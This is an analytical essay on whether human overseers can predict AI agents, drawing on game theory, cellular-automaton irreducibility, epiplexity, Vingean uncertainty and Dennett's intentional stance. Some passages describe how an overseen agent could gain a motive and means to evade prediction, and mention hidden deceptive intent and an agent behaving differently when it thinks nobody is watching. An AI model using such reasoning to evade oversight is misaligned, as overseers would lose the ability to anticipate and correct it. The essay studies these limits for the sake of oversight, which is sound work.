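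The theorem concerns a two-player game with finitely many options, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It requires that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other), both players randomise over all their options. Each payoff includes a small random amount, fixed before play begins, and each player sees only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, give less weight to later rounds, and learn about each other only from observed actions. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between their forecast probabilities and the true ones shrinks to zero, which still allows occasional mistakes.

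For finite games in general, Foster and Young prove only that this failure has a positive probability when the random amounts follow a normal distribution. Under their theorem, whoever fails need not be the overseer, and predictions need not fail every day. In their manuscript, they describe bad predictions in "almost every time period", but in the published abstract they claim only "a positive fraction of the time".

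The theorem is about players, whose own moves influence the opponent they are trying to predict. An observer who doesn't play may predict better. Foster and Young give the example of *fictitious play*, in which each player uses the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as a forecast and chooses the best response to it. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails settle at their equilibrium values, so an observer could predict those frequencies even though the players never learn to predict each other's next move. The theorem also doesn't cover an overseer who can read the agent's payoffs from its code.

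In theory, the players themselves can learn to predict each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that they do so if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give positive probability to the strategies the other players are really using. This condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on beliefs about the others' strategies, which in turn depend on the others' beliefs. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues construct a large class of strategies that meets it. They use a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that lets programs make consistent predictions about programs that consult the same device. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that Foster and Young's argument fails here because the oracle can make the values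 of heads and tails exactly equal.

These strategies are only *limit-computable*. A program can approximate them more and more closely, but it cannot compute how close it is. So although the result is a good answer to a question in game theory, it gives little practical help to an overseer with a deadline.

### When an overseen agent could evade prediction

Relative computing power decides Scriven's contest only if the agent has a motive to be unpredictable and some access to the prediction. The agent can get this access by reading the prediction or by knowing enough about the overseer to recalculate it. Many overseen agents lack one or both. A route planner that always returns the shortest route will return the same route whether or not the clerk has predicted it, though the clerk may still be unable to do the calculation.

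Oversight can give an agent a reason to avoid being predicted. The van's agent has such a reason only because it loses twenty minutes when it is predicted correctly. An agent that loses something whenever its overseer anticipates it has the same reason, if it takes that loss into account when choosing what to do.

The overseer partly controls the agent's access. Scriven accepts that a predictor with data or a method unknown to the agent can succeed for as long as these stay secret. But acting on a prediction can reveal it, so he recommends saving secret data until there is a lot to gain by using it. An agent without access can also choose at random. If it tosses a fair coin to choose the gate, the overseer will be right half the time, no matter how much computing power the overseer has.

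Some evidence suggests that AI agents can reason about opponents in the way Scriven's argument requires. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model agents played poker against each other. Those with memory formed predictions about their opponents, and some also reasoned, for example, that an opponent had adapted to their re-raises. Only agents with memory bluffed *because* they expected a particular opponent to fold. Poker rewards this behaviour, so the experiment is evidence that agents can reason this way, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so against an overseer.

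People do not usually take this kind of reasoning very far. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) reports an estimate, based on a large collection of games, that people reason an average of about 1.5 levels deep, or roughly one or two steps of "she thinks that I think". The survey also describes tests in which artificial agents playing games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors gained no significant benefit from reasoning more than two levels deep. In simple games, then, being able to reason many levels deep may help an agent less than one would expect.

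An overseer can also notice that it is losing without understanding how. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) study agents whose models of their opponents are too shallow to represent what a deeper opponent is doing. They add a mechanism that compares the opponent's behaviour with what the agent expected. If the two do not match, the agent stops trusting its model and acts defensively, for instance by quitting the game at some loss to itself. In two simulated games, the mechanism reduced how much deeper opponents could exploit the agent.

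The depot's overseer could do something similar. If the van has avoided the inspector twenty days in a row, luck is a poor explanation, because guessing would produce such a run about once in a million tries. The overseer can then stop predicting and toss a coin each morning to decide where the inspector goes. As long as the agent cannot see the result, the inspector will catch the van half the time, even if the agent has a thousand times the overseer's computing power. With fifty gates the inspector would catch it only one day in fifty, so the method works best when the agent has few options.

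## Irreducible processes, coarse descriptions and what looks random to a limited observer

An overseer who cannot predict exactly what an agent will do may still predict the part that matters. The clerk at the depot might need to know only that the van will be back by noon, whatever the order of its stops. Under premise (3), no shortcut gives the overseer the agent's decision, but a shortcut to one fact about it might be enough. Physicists have looked for shortcuts of this kind in *cellular automata*, which are simple enough to search systematically.

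### Computational irreducibility

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell gets a new value that depends only on its current value and the values of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight different patterns, so a rule consists of eight outputs, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. Rule 110 has these outputs:

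| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1 with zeros on both sides, rule 110 produces these rows:

```
Step 0   00000001
Step 1   00000011
Step 2   00000111
Step 3   00001101
Step 4   00011111
Step 5   00110001
Step 6   01110011
Step 7   11010111
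```

On longer rows, small patterns move across a regular background and interact in complicated ways when they meet. Rule 128 is much simpler. It makes a cell 1 only if the cell and both its neighbours were 1, so a run of 1s loses one cell at each end at every step. We can calculate that a run of 1,001 will have a single 1 left after 500 steps without running the automaton.

A process is *computationally irreducible* if no method finds its outcome much faster than running it does. The cellular automaton Rule 128 is reducible. Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that irreducible processes are common in nature, and that this is why complex systems are so hard to predict.

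Much of this is conjecture. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that Wolfram based his claim that most complicated-looking rules are irreducible on numerical experiments. They also note that the definition of irreducibility is loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule for which they know of a relevant proof. It is *universal*, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. Some questions about its long-run behaviour are therefore undecidable, such as whether an arbitrary starting row will ever settle down.

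Israeli and Goldenfeld use undecidability as their working definition of irreducibility, but the two are different. The row that rule 110 produces after a million steps is decidable, and universality alone doesn't show that finding it takes a million steps' worth of work. They even found that many patterns of 21 cells can no longer occur after enough steps, so a lookup table that leaves them out is only about 3% of the full size. Wolfram calls modest reductions like this "superficial reducibility", though nobody has drawn a sharp line between it and real reducibility.

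### Observers that merge states

Wolfram's *Observer Theory* describes an observer as a system that treats many different states of the world as equivalent. One example is a piston that measures gas pressure. Huge numbers of molecules hit the piston, but it moves as a rigid object, so it responds only to their combined force. Any two arrangements of molecules that push equally hard give the same reading.

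On this account, people can predict some of what an irreducible process does because they track only a few features, and those features follow simpler rules. Wolfram holds that every irreducible process contains such "pockets" of reducibility. The rest looks random to an observer with too little computing power to trace it, even if simple rules determine it. An observer can also ignore too many differences between inputs, and would learn nothing if it treated them all as equivalent.

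*Observer Theory* is an essay and proves none of this. Its claim that irreducibility is common rests on Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a hypothesis. It also claims that the main laws of twentieth-century physics follow from the limits of observers, but nothing about oversight depends on that claim. The suggestion that irreducible processes have predictable coarse features matters here because researchers can test it.

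### Coarse-graining the 256 rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld had already tested a version of this suggestion in 2004, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. *Coarse-graining* a description merges many of its detailed states into one. Their procedure for coarse-graining an automaton has three steps.

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Assign a coarse symbol to every possible block, giving at least two different blocks the same symbol.
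3. Look for a coarse rule that makes two calculations agree. One runs the original automaton for N steps and then coarse-grains the result. The other coarse-grains the starting row and then runs the coarse rule for one step.

If the two calculations agree for every starting row, anyone who wants only the coarse symbols can run the coarse rule instead of the original. Israeli and Goldenfeld required the agreement to be exact.

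Their best example is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. It makes a cell 1 if all three cells were 1, or if one neighbour was the only 1 among the three. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells, with 111 becoming a coarse 1 and every other block a coarse 0. The coarse rule turned out to be rule 128, the one with the easy shortcut. Here is rule 146 from two starting rows that differ in one cell, with zeros on both sides:

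| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 010 111 111 111 000 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | 100 011 111 110 100 |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | 010 101 111 100 010 |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 000 000 111 010 101 |

Both starting rows have the coarse version 0 1 1 1 0, which rule 128 turns into 0 0 1 0 0. At step 3, both detailed rows have this coarse version, although they now differ in three of the cells shown. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that differences like this can spread without limit in rule 146, and the coarse description leaves all of them out.

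They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions that swap 0 and 1. They do not know whether these rules cannot be coarse-grained or whether the search was too small. They tried all 65,534 ways to sort the possible blocks of four cells into two kinds, but for blocks of five there are more than four billion ways.

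This is the main evidence against premise (3). Even if a process has no known shortcut for computing its exact state, there can be an exact shortcut for computing some facts about that state. But nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so rule 110 is the strongest test.

### What was left of rule 110

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained rule 110 in two ways, and neither would help someone who wanted to know what it was computing.

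The first way merges only blocks whose differences have no long-term effect, so the coarse automaton can still do everything that rule 110 does in the long run and is just as hard to predict. With blocks of six cells, merging reduces 64 possible blocks to 63 symbols. With blocks of twelve, it removes 1,131 of 4,096.

The second way gives a completely predictable but trivial result. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, which can appear only in a starting row. If 01010 becomes a coarse 1 and all other five-cell blocks become a coarse 0, the coarse row follows rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 after one coarse step. This coarse description is close to Wolfram's observer that treats all inputs as equivalent.

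Israeli and Goldenfeld anticipated the objection that this is trivial and looked for a better example. They found one in a universal automaton with 14 symbols that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed. The design leaves some entries of the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged. Grouping the automaton's cells in pairs then gives a coarse version with four symbols in which nothing ever changes. This version shows where three kinds of permanent structure are, but it shows nothing about the more complicated activity around them.

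A coarse description can also be predictable because it leaves out the part of a process that is hard to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, without affecting each other. Someone who looks only at the digits can predict them easily but learns nothing about the letters.

Other coarse descriptions keep the information people care about. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty and otherwise stays put. Coarse-graining it by the number of cars in each pair of cells gives an automaton whose three symbols roughly represent empty road, flowing traffic and traffic jams, which might be all a driver needs to know to choose a route.

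The existence of *some* predictable description is therefore weak evidence that oversight is possible. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested thousands of randomly chosen automata and found that the share with at least one impossible block approaches 100% as blocks get larger. Every such automaton can be reduced to rule 0 in the same trivial way. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture, with numerical evidence but no proof, that more interesting coarse descriptions also become common at large scales, because one short rule generates the whole table for large blocks and leaves many regularities in it.

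They also ask whether the choice of a coarse description is subjective, and answer that the automaton determines which descriptions work and the observer chooses among those. An overseer has the same limited freedom. The overseer may want to know whether an agent will cause harm, but "harmful" and "harmless" may not form a description with its own simple rule.

### Simple processes that look random

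A process can look random to an observer even if it is fast and has a short program. *Pseudorandom generators*, which programmers use to produce random-looking numbers, are the standard example. A generator G takes a short random *seed* of k bits and stretches it into a longer string of n bits. It counts as pseudorandom if no test that runs in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of k steps) can tell its output from coin tosses. More exactly, for every such test A, the difference

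|Pr[A(output of G) = "yes"] − Pr[A(coin tosses) = "yes"]|

must shrink faster than 1/k^c for every fixed power c. This is equivalent to saying that no such method can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing.

Suppose a generator stretches a seed of 256 bits into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2^256 (about 10^77) seeds, find the one that fits the first few thousand bits, and predict the rest. To an observer with realistic resources, the output looks like a million coin tosses. Anyone who has the seed can produce the whole string almost at once. One widely used generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

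The time hierarchy theorem applies to observers slower than the process they are watching. The output of a pseudorandom generator can look random even to an observer much faster than the generator, as long as the observer lacks the seed. This result requires *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that they exist.

Some coarse facts remain easy to predict. Even without the seed, an observer can be almost certain that between 498,000 and 502,000 of the million bits are 1s. If the generator differed from coin tosses in this respect, counting the 1s would quickly reveal the difference.

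### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Standard information theory does not capture this difference between observers. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an observer with unlimited computation would be about the million-bit string, and it is at most 256 bits because the seed determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues define two quantities that depend on how much computation the observer can do.

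Let X be random data and let T be a limit on computing steps. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible values of X and runs within T steps. A program costs its own length in bits, written |P|, plus the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. A value to which the program gives probability 1/8 takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to record, so a program that predicts well makes the data cheap. Let P* be the program with the lowest total cost:

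P* = the program that minimises |P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of P*, which measures the structure that the observer can find. The *time-bounded entropy* is the average of log₂(1/P*(X)), which measures what still looks random to the observer.

A million coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any program can. Finzi and colleagues prove that the n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator looks like coin tosses to an observer limited to polynomial time. Its time-bounded entropy is almost n bits, and its epiplexity stays close to a constant.

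They also estimated both quantities for cellular automata. They trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps from random starting rows of 64 cells, under three rules.

| Rule | What the process does | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Shifts the row one cell and swaps 0s and 1s at each step | Low | Low |
| 30 | Produces patterns that look random | Highest | Almost none |
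| 54 | Produces small patterns that move and collide | Medium | High |

The models learned rule 15 quickly, kept improving on rule 54 with more training, and made no progress on rule 30. Rule 30 is also one of the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain. Two quite different searches therefore found no usable structure in rule 30, although neither proves that there is none.

In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows. The direct model did better when computing power was limited, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. They think it was learning which patterns move and what happens when they collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step model did better and the epiplexity suddenly fell, probably because that model had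 learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The observer with less computing power had needed the longer program. An overseer who cannot repeat an agent's computation may similarly need to know more about the agent's habits than one who can.

Finding causes can also be harder than finding effects. A model learned to predict the result of eight steps of rule 30 as well as possible, but when it had to infer the starting row from the result, it predicted less accurately than the data allowed. When part of the starting row was hidden, the computation a model needed for four steps of rule 30 grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. An overseer who sees only an agent's actions, or only some of its inputs, may face similar difficulties.

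Their main comparison outside automata covered web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random to the models, mostly in the exact pixel values. Even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

These figures are estimates from trained networks, and a better network might find structure that these missed. Finzi and colleagues used two estimation methods. The simpler one is not rigorous and usually gives values several times higher, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly. Epiplexity also measures only the amount of structure, regardless of what that structure describes. An agent's behaviour could have high epiplexity because of its writing style and still leave an overseer unable to predict whether the agent would steal.

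### Does autonomy make an agent unpredictable?

Azadi (2025) claims to prove, in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, that every autonomous system has undecidable behaviour. If this were true, making an agent more autonomous would make some of its behaviour impossible for any overseer to predict, however much computing power the overseer had.

The claim depends on what "autonomous" means. Azadi requires an internal state that does not depend only on current inputs, actions that come partly from the agent's internal logic, and the ability to read from and write to the environment. A thermostat with a timer meets all three conditions. It records how long the heating has been on, uses this to time when it switches the heating off, and measures and changes the room's temperature. But it has few internal states, and an engineer can work out everything it will do in an ordinary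 room.

The proof adds to the definition of an agent. It assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, then matches the agent's internal states to those of a universal computer, sets the agent's decision rule to that computer's program, and uses the environment as unlimited memory. This shows that *some* agents that fit the definition can carry out any computation, but not that all of them can. The thermostat has neither the necessary states nor the program.

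Azadi's formula for irreducibility has a separate problem. It requires the shortest program that turns a process's input into its output to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program already does this, and its length stays the same however long it runs. No process whose running time grows without limit can satisfy the formula, so it excludes rule 110, which Azadi uses as an example of irreducibility. Pseudorandom generators also show the mistake, because their programs are short but their outputs are hard to predict.

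One can still make the weaker claim that some questions about an agent with unlimited memory that can run any program are undecidable. But this follows from Turing's theorem and doesn't depend on the agent being autonomous. It also concerns what the agent *could* compute, and what it does in a particular case may still be predictable. For example, a laptop can run rule 110, but its owner can still predict that clicking on the calendar will open it.

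Azadi does not apply the result to AI. The paper says AI systems cannot have genuine agency or autonomy, and it lists the assumption of unlimited resources as a limitation. For AI safety, it recommends external controls and rigorous verification of the systems' behavior.

### Does irreducibility defeat interpretability?

*Interpretability* research tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal data. One argument in online discussions of AI safety is that irreducibility makes this a poor basis for predicting advanced agents. Proponents compare large networks to brains and ecosystems, whose behaviour often seems impossible to predict in detail without letting them run. If an agent and its surroundings are irreducible in the same way, studying the agent's internals provides no shortcut to predicting its behaviour. Researchers would have to run the agent in an exact copy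 of its environment, or rely on simple, coarse models that predict only a few things. The main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a very expensive attempt to simulate the brain that, on this view, failed because the brain is irreducible.

Critics reply that people predict each other all the time from goals, habits, tendencies and knowledge, without simulating neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. If interpretability could find similar features in a network, it would be useful even if nobody could predict the network's exact outputs. Interpretability researchers also have advantages over neuroscientists, because they can easily read every value inside a network, repeat an experiment as often as they like, and watch the network change during training.

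Defenders of the argument accept that an agent's goals and habits can be used to make useful predictions. They claim, more narrowly, that intentions are hard to identify from internal data and that findings may not hold in unfamiliar environments. They think deceptive intent is probably a fine-grained feature, which a coarse model of the agent's internals would miss.

The narrower claim may be right, but irreducibility does little to support it. Nobody has proved that any large network is irreducible, and the automata show that an irreducible process can have predictable coarse features. Those features can stay predictable to varying degrees in new environments. Critics point out that nearly all sciences use coarse models, and that these work much better in chemistry than in ecology. The analogy with ecosystems cannot establish which of the two interpretability resembles, so that will take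 experiments on networks.

### Which properties survive coarse-graining

Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for a good coarse description also applies to an overseer's summary of an agent. If two situations have the same description in the summary, their outcomes must also have the same description as each other.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and its overseer sees a daily summary of their number and average size. The summary is probably enough to predict how much the agent will spend this month, because small differences between invoices mostly cancel out. But the overseer can't use it to predict whether the agent will pay a fraudster, because two days with identical summaries could differ by one digit in one account number, with the agent paying a fraudster on only one of those days.

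The overseer can add detail to the summary, such as whether each account number is on an approved list. This works if the overseer knows which detail matters. If the outcome depends on something inside the agent, such as whether it has concluded that nobody is watching, the summary has to include that too, and the overseer needs a way to measure it.

Overseers can also accept less than Israeli and Goldenfeld, who required the coarse rule to be right for every starting row. A summary that predicts spending to within 2% in most months is good enough for a budget, but a bank might not accept a summary that misses one theft in a thousand.

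Premise (3) therefore has to be tested separately for each property an overseer cares about. Deception, theft and serious harm by AI agents could each be more like the monthly total, which survives coarse-graining, or the single digit, which does not.

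## Predicting goals and outcomes instead of moves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A spectator who knew little more than the rules could seldom have predicted its next move, but could safely have predicted that it would beat any ordinary club player. The result of a game is a coarse description of it, like the ones Israeli and Goldenfeld found for cellular automata. The spectator can predict the result by knowing Deep Blue's goal and how good it is at achieving it.

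### Vingean uncertainty

An observer can be unsure of a more capable agent's moves but fairly sure of the result. Writers on AI safety call this *Vingean uncertainty*, after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he could not write a story about a character far more intelligent than himself.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains why a stronger player's moves are hard to predict. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's chess moves could play as well as Deep Blue by copying them. A weaker player therefore can't always predict them, at least without a machine's help. The principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach. Most adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can outplay them.

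The result of a game can be easier to predict than the moves that produce it. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator knows that exactly one of them wins but can't tell which. The spectator gives each move a 5% chance of being played, and would do the same if a player who picks moves at random took over. But the random player has a 5% chance of winning, while Deep Blue will almost certainly win because it is very likely to find the winning move.

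A spectator who could work out the winning move would know both the move and the result. Only an observer who has not done the calculation can be confident of the result while unsure of the move. Such an observer should also judge a surprising move by who made it. A move that looks bad is probably better than it looks if Deep Blue made it, but probably a blunder if the random player did.

Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched for moves and scored positions, and they approved the design without knowing which moves it would play. Arbital notes that any agent that builds a more capable successor likewise knows how the successor chooses its actions and approves the design without knowing what those actions will be.

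This kind of prediction counts against premise (5), which holds that checking a decision requires predicting or following it. The spectator has good reason to believe that Deep Blue's move will help it win, even without predicting the move or following the search behind it. But this belief is only probably true, and the reason for it depends on knowing that Deep Blue plays to win.

### Options the observer has not imagined

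A chess spectator can list the legal moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a harder case, *strong* cognitive uncontainability, in which an agent can succeed by means that the observer did not imagine and would not recognise as successful if shown them. Its example is people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might think of running river water over the walls, but not of an air conditioner. Even with a sketch of one, they could not tell that it would work, because they did not know the physics behind it.

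The difference matters to an overseer who wants to limit an agent. If a depot has two gates, the overseer can guard both without predicting which one the van will use. This fails if there is a third exit the overseer doesn't know about. The overseer could instead permit only the actions on a list, but something has to enforce the list. A fanciful example on Arbital describes a program that plays noughts and crosses but can also turn its circuits into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. It shows that the rules of a game do not limit what the computer playing it can do.

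Arbital points out that an agent less capable than its observer can still be surprising, because it may search among possibilities that people tend to neglect. Even the flips of a fair coin, which has no intelligence, are harder to predict than Deep Blue's moves. Surprising behaviour is therefore weak evidence of superior intelligence.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has turned the reasoning behind Vinge's principle into a proof about *superintelligence*, meaning a system smarter than any person. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

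(a) A superintelligence is smarter than any person, by definition.

(b) Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.

(c) That person can then make the same decisions.

(d) Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.

(e) So some person is as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts (a), so (b) is false.

One difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on Arbital's article, is that someone with enough time and paper could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who spent a minute on each would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. If speed doesn't count towards being smart, this person is as smart as Deep Blue, and no program that people could run by hand would satisfy (a). If speed does count, then (d) is false, because reaching the same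 decision centuries later doesn't make someone as smart.

Adding a deadline repairs the proof. It then shows that if a system is smarter than every person at making decisions in time, no person can match all its decisions in time. But this is true by the definition of "smarter", and we cannot use it to determine which systems are smarter in this sense or whether a shortcut exists for predicting a particular one.

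A predictor may also have tools. An overseer with a second copy of the agent, running on a faster computer, could learn the agent's decisions in advance without being especially smart. Step (d) fails here because the person and the computer make the decisions together. Running such a copy may be impractical, but the proof does not address practicality.

The proof also works only if the person can predict all, or nearly all, of the system's decisions. A beginner can predict Deep Blue's reply when it is in check and has only one legal move, but this doesn't make the beginner a good player. A clerk who knows the van's Monday route from experience is no better at planning a route for new stops. People can also predict a decision without seeing its merits. A commenter on the online post *more on predicting agents* notes that someone might predict a rival's strategy correctly, underestimate it,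 and use a worse one. At most, the proof shows that a superintelligence makes *some* decisions that unaided people cannot predict in time, and these may or may not include the dangerous ones.

Yampolskiy's proof concerns only exact prediction. He accepts that people may do better than chance, and that they can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. This leaves a lot of room for oversight. An overseer might be satisfied to know that an agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of paying an unapproved account, even if they can't predict which invoice it will pay next.

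Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make it impossible for AI to be 100% safe. His proof does not show this, though it may be true for other reasons. If none of the actions open to an agent could do serious harm, the overseer would not need to know which one the agent would choose.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the intentional stance by asking how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves. Dennett describes three approaches:

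- From the *physical stance*, the player traces electrical signals through the machine. This would work in principle, but there are far too many of them.
- From the *design stance*, the player follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine carries them out correctly. Dennett wrote that the best chess computers had already become too complex for this, even for their own designers.
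- From the *intentional stance*, the player asks what goals and information the computer has, and then works out the most rational move.

The intentional stance suits a bounded observer because it lets the observer predict a decision without modeling the process that produces it. Dennett's example is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. We assume the mouse believes what it sees and wants to eat and stay alive, so we predict that it will go right. This takes a second or two, and we don't have to know anything about the mouse's brain.

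To use this method, an observer has to decide which beliefs to attribute. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* describes Dennett's rule of thumb of starting with the truths that are relevant to the system's desires and that its senses have made available. The observer would attribute to the mouse a belief about the cat it can see, but not about a cat behind the wall.

Dennett says that treating a chess computer as if it had beliefs gives the right predictions, without claiming that it really has them. He also thinks the stance picks out something real. In *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians with enough computing power to predict every movement a stockbroker's fingers make while phoning in an order for 500 General Motors shares. If they did not also see the stockbroker as someone with beliefs and desires, they would miss a pattern. The stockbroker could have placed the same order by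 letter, with completely different movements, and someone who knew what the stockbroker wanted could have predicted the order either way.

According to Dennett, predictions of this kind fail in several situations:

- The observer doesn't know the system's goals or what information it has.
- Several actions serve the goals equally well.
- The observer is worse than the system at working out the best action.
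- The system has design flaws, or it is not rational.

Vinge's principle describes an observer who is worse than the agent at working out the best action. The observer can't derive the agent's move from its goal but can still expect the agent to achieve the goal. Flaws in the agent are harder to deal with. The observer can allow for each flaw as it comes to light, but Dennett says that each correction makes prediction more cumbersome, until the observer has to go back to the design stance.

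An overseer's most serious problem is not knowing an agent's goals, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal them. In Dennett's example, a man standing under a tree shows that he believes it is raining if he wants to stay dry, but the same behaviour suggests that he believes it is sunny if he wants shade. We can start from what animals need to survive and reproduce, because natural selection has shaped them to pursue it. For an AI agent, we can start from its training objective, but the agent may have learned a different goal that led to the same behaviour during training.

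### What past behaviour reveals about new situations

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far an agent's past behaviour determines what it will do in a new environment. They place no limit on the observer's computing power or the amount of data, so the limits they find would remain even if the observer could compute far more than the agent. They make three assumptions about the agent:

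- It acts as if it had a *world model*, a set of cause-and-effect rules about its environment. The rules may include factors that nobody observes.
- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model. Utility is a score between 0 and 1, and the observer can see it.
- It is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

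The observer also needs data on what follows every possible decision, including those the agent normally avoids. With all this, the observer can predict the agent in the familiar environment by calculating which decision is best, but prediction becomes difficult when something changes.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the AI nor the observer can tell which type a patient is. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. Here a 1 under a treatment means that it works, and a 0 means that it doesn't:

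| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI prescribes B. Now suppose a hospital uses the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. But nobody has seen how either treatment works on types 2, 3 and 5 at level 1, so the AI could believe anything about those cases without contradicting the data.

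Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients, and B works for both, so the AI might expect B to work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of patients. Treatment A works for type 4 but not type 1, so the AI might expect it to work for anywhere between 20% and 80%. The AI's estimate of B's success rate minus A's therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The AI will choose B if this difference is positive and A if it is negative. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit all the past data. In one, B works for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%.

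The general bound compares one decision's worst case with another's best case. Let *q* be the share of past cases in which the new condition already held, and suppose the decision does not affect this share. Let *a* and *b* be the average utilities of A and B in those cases. When the observer knows nothing else about the individual case, A can be ruled out if and only if

q × b > q × a + (1 − q)

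The left side is B's worst case, in which B achieves nothing in unfamiliar conditions, and the right side is A's best case, in which A always succeeds in them. In the example, q is 0.4, b is 1 and a is 0.5, so the left side is 0.4, the right side is 0.8, and the observer can't rule out A. The observer could have ruled out A if more than two-thirds of past patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates. A more general formula covers cases in which the AI has other information about the patient.

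"If and only if" means that no other analysis of the same data could do better without further assumptions. Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows if the observer has watched the agent in several environments or knows more about what causes what. But if the observer and the agent know only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, not how, past behaviour cannot rule out any decision.

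So far, the observer has known the AI's goal. Bellot and colleagues then suppose that the AI pursues its own idea of health, which might differ from the one the observer measures. If the AI also counts as successes at least 90% of the outcomes the observer does, the range widens from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.64, 0.82]. If the observer doesn't know how the two ideas of health are related, the range is [−1, 1], which includes every possible value.

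These bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, however contrived. Real agents may tend to learn simpler models, so an observer could often predict better than the bounds imply. But the observer would need evidence of that tendency, which cannot come from the behaviour in the data. The assumption that the agent maximises utility exactly is also unrealistic. Bellot and colleagues show how to relax it, but this makes it harder for the observer to rule out decisions.

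### Logical induction

An overseer who lacks only the time to run an agent's program is like the person in Savage's example who bets on a remote digit of π. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it requires a reasoner to be as sure of the correct digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners who have not finished calculating. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Each day the reasoner sets prices, traders buy and sell at them, and a slow process proves a few more statements.

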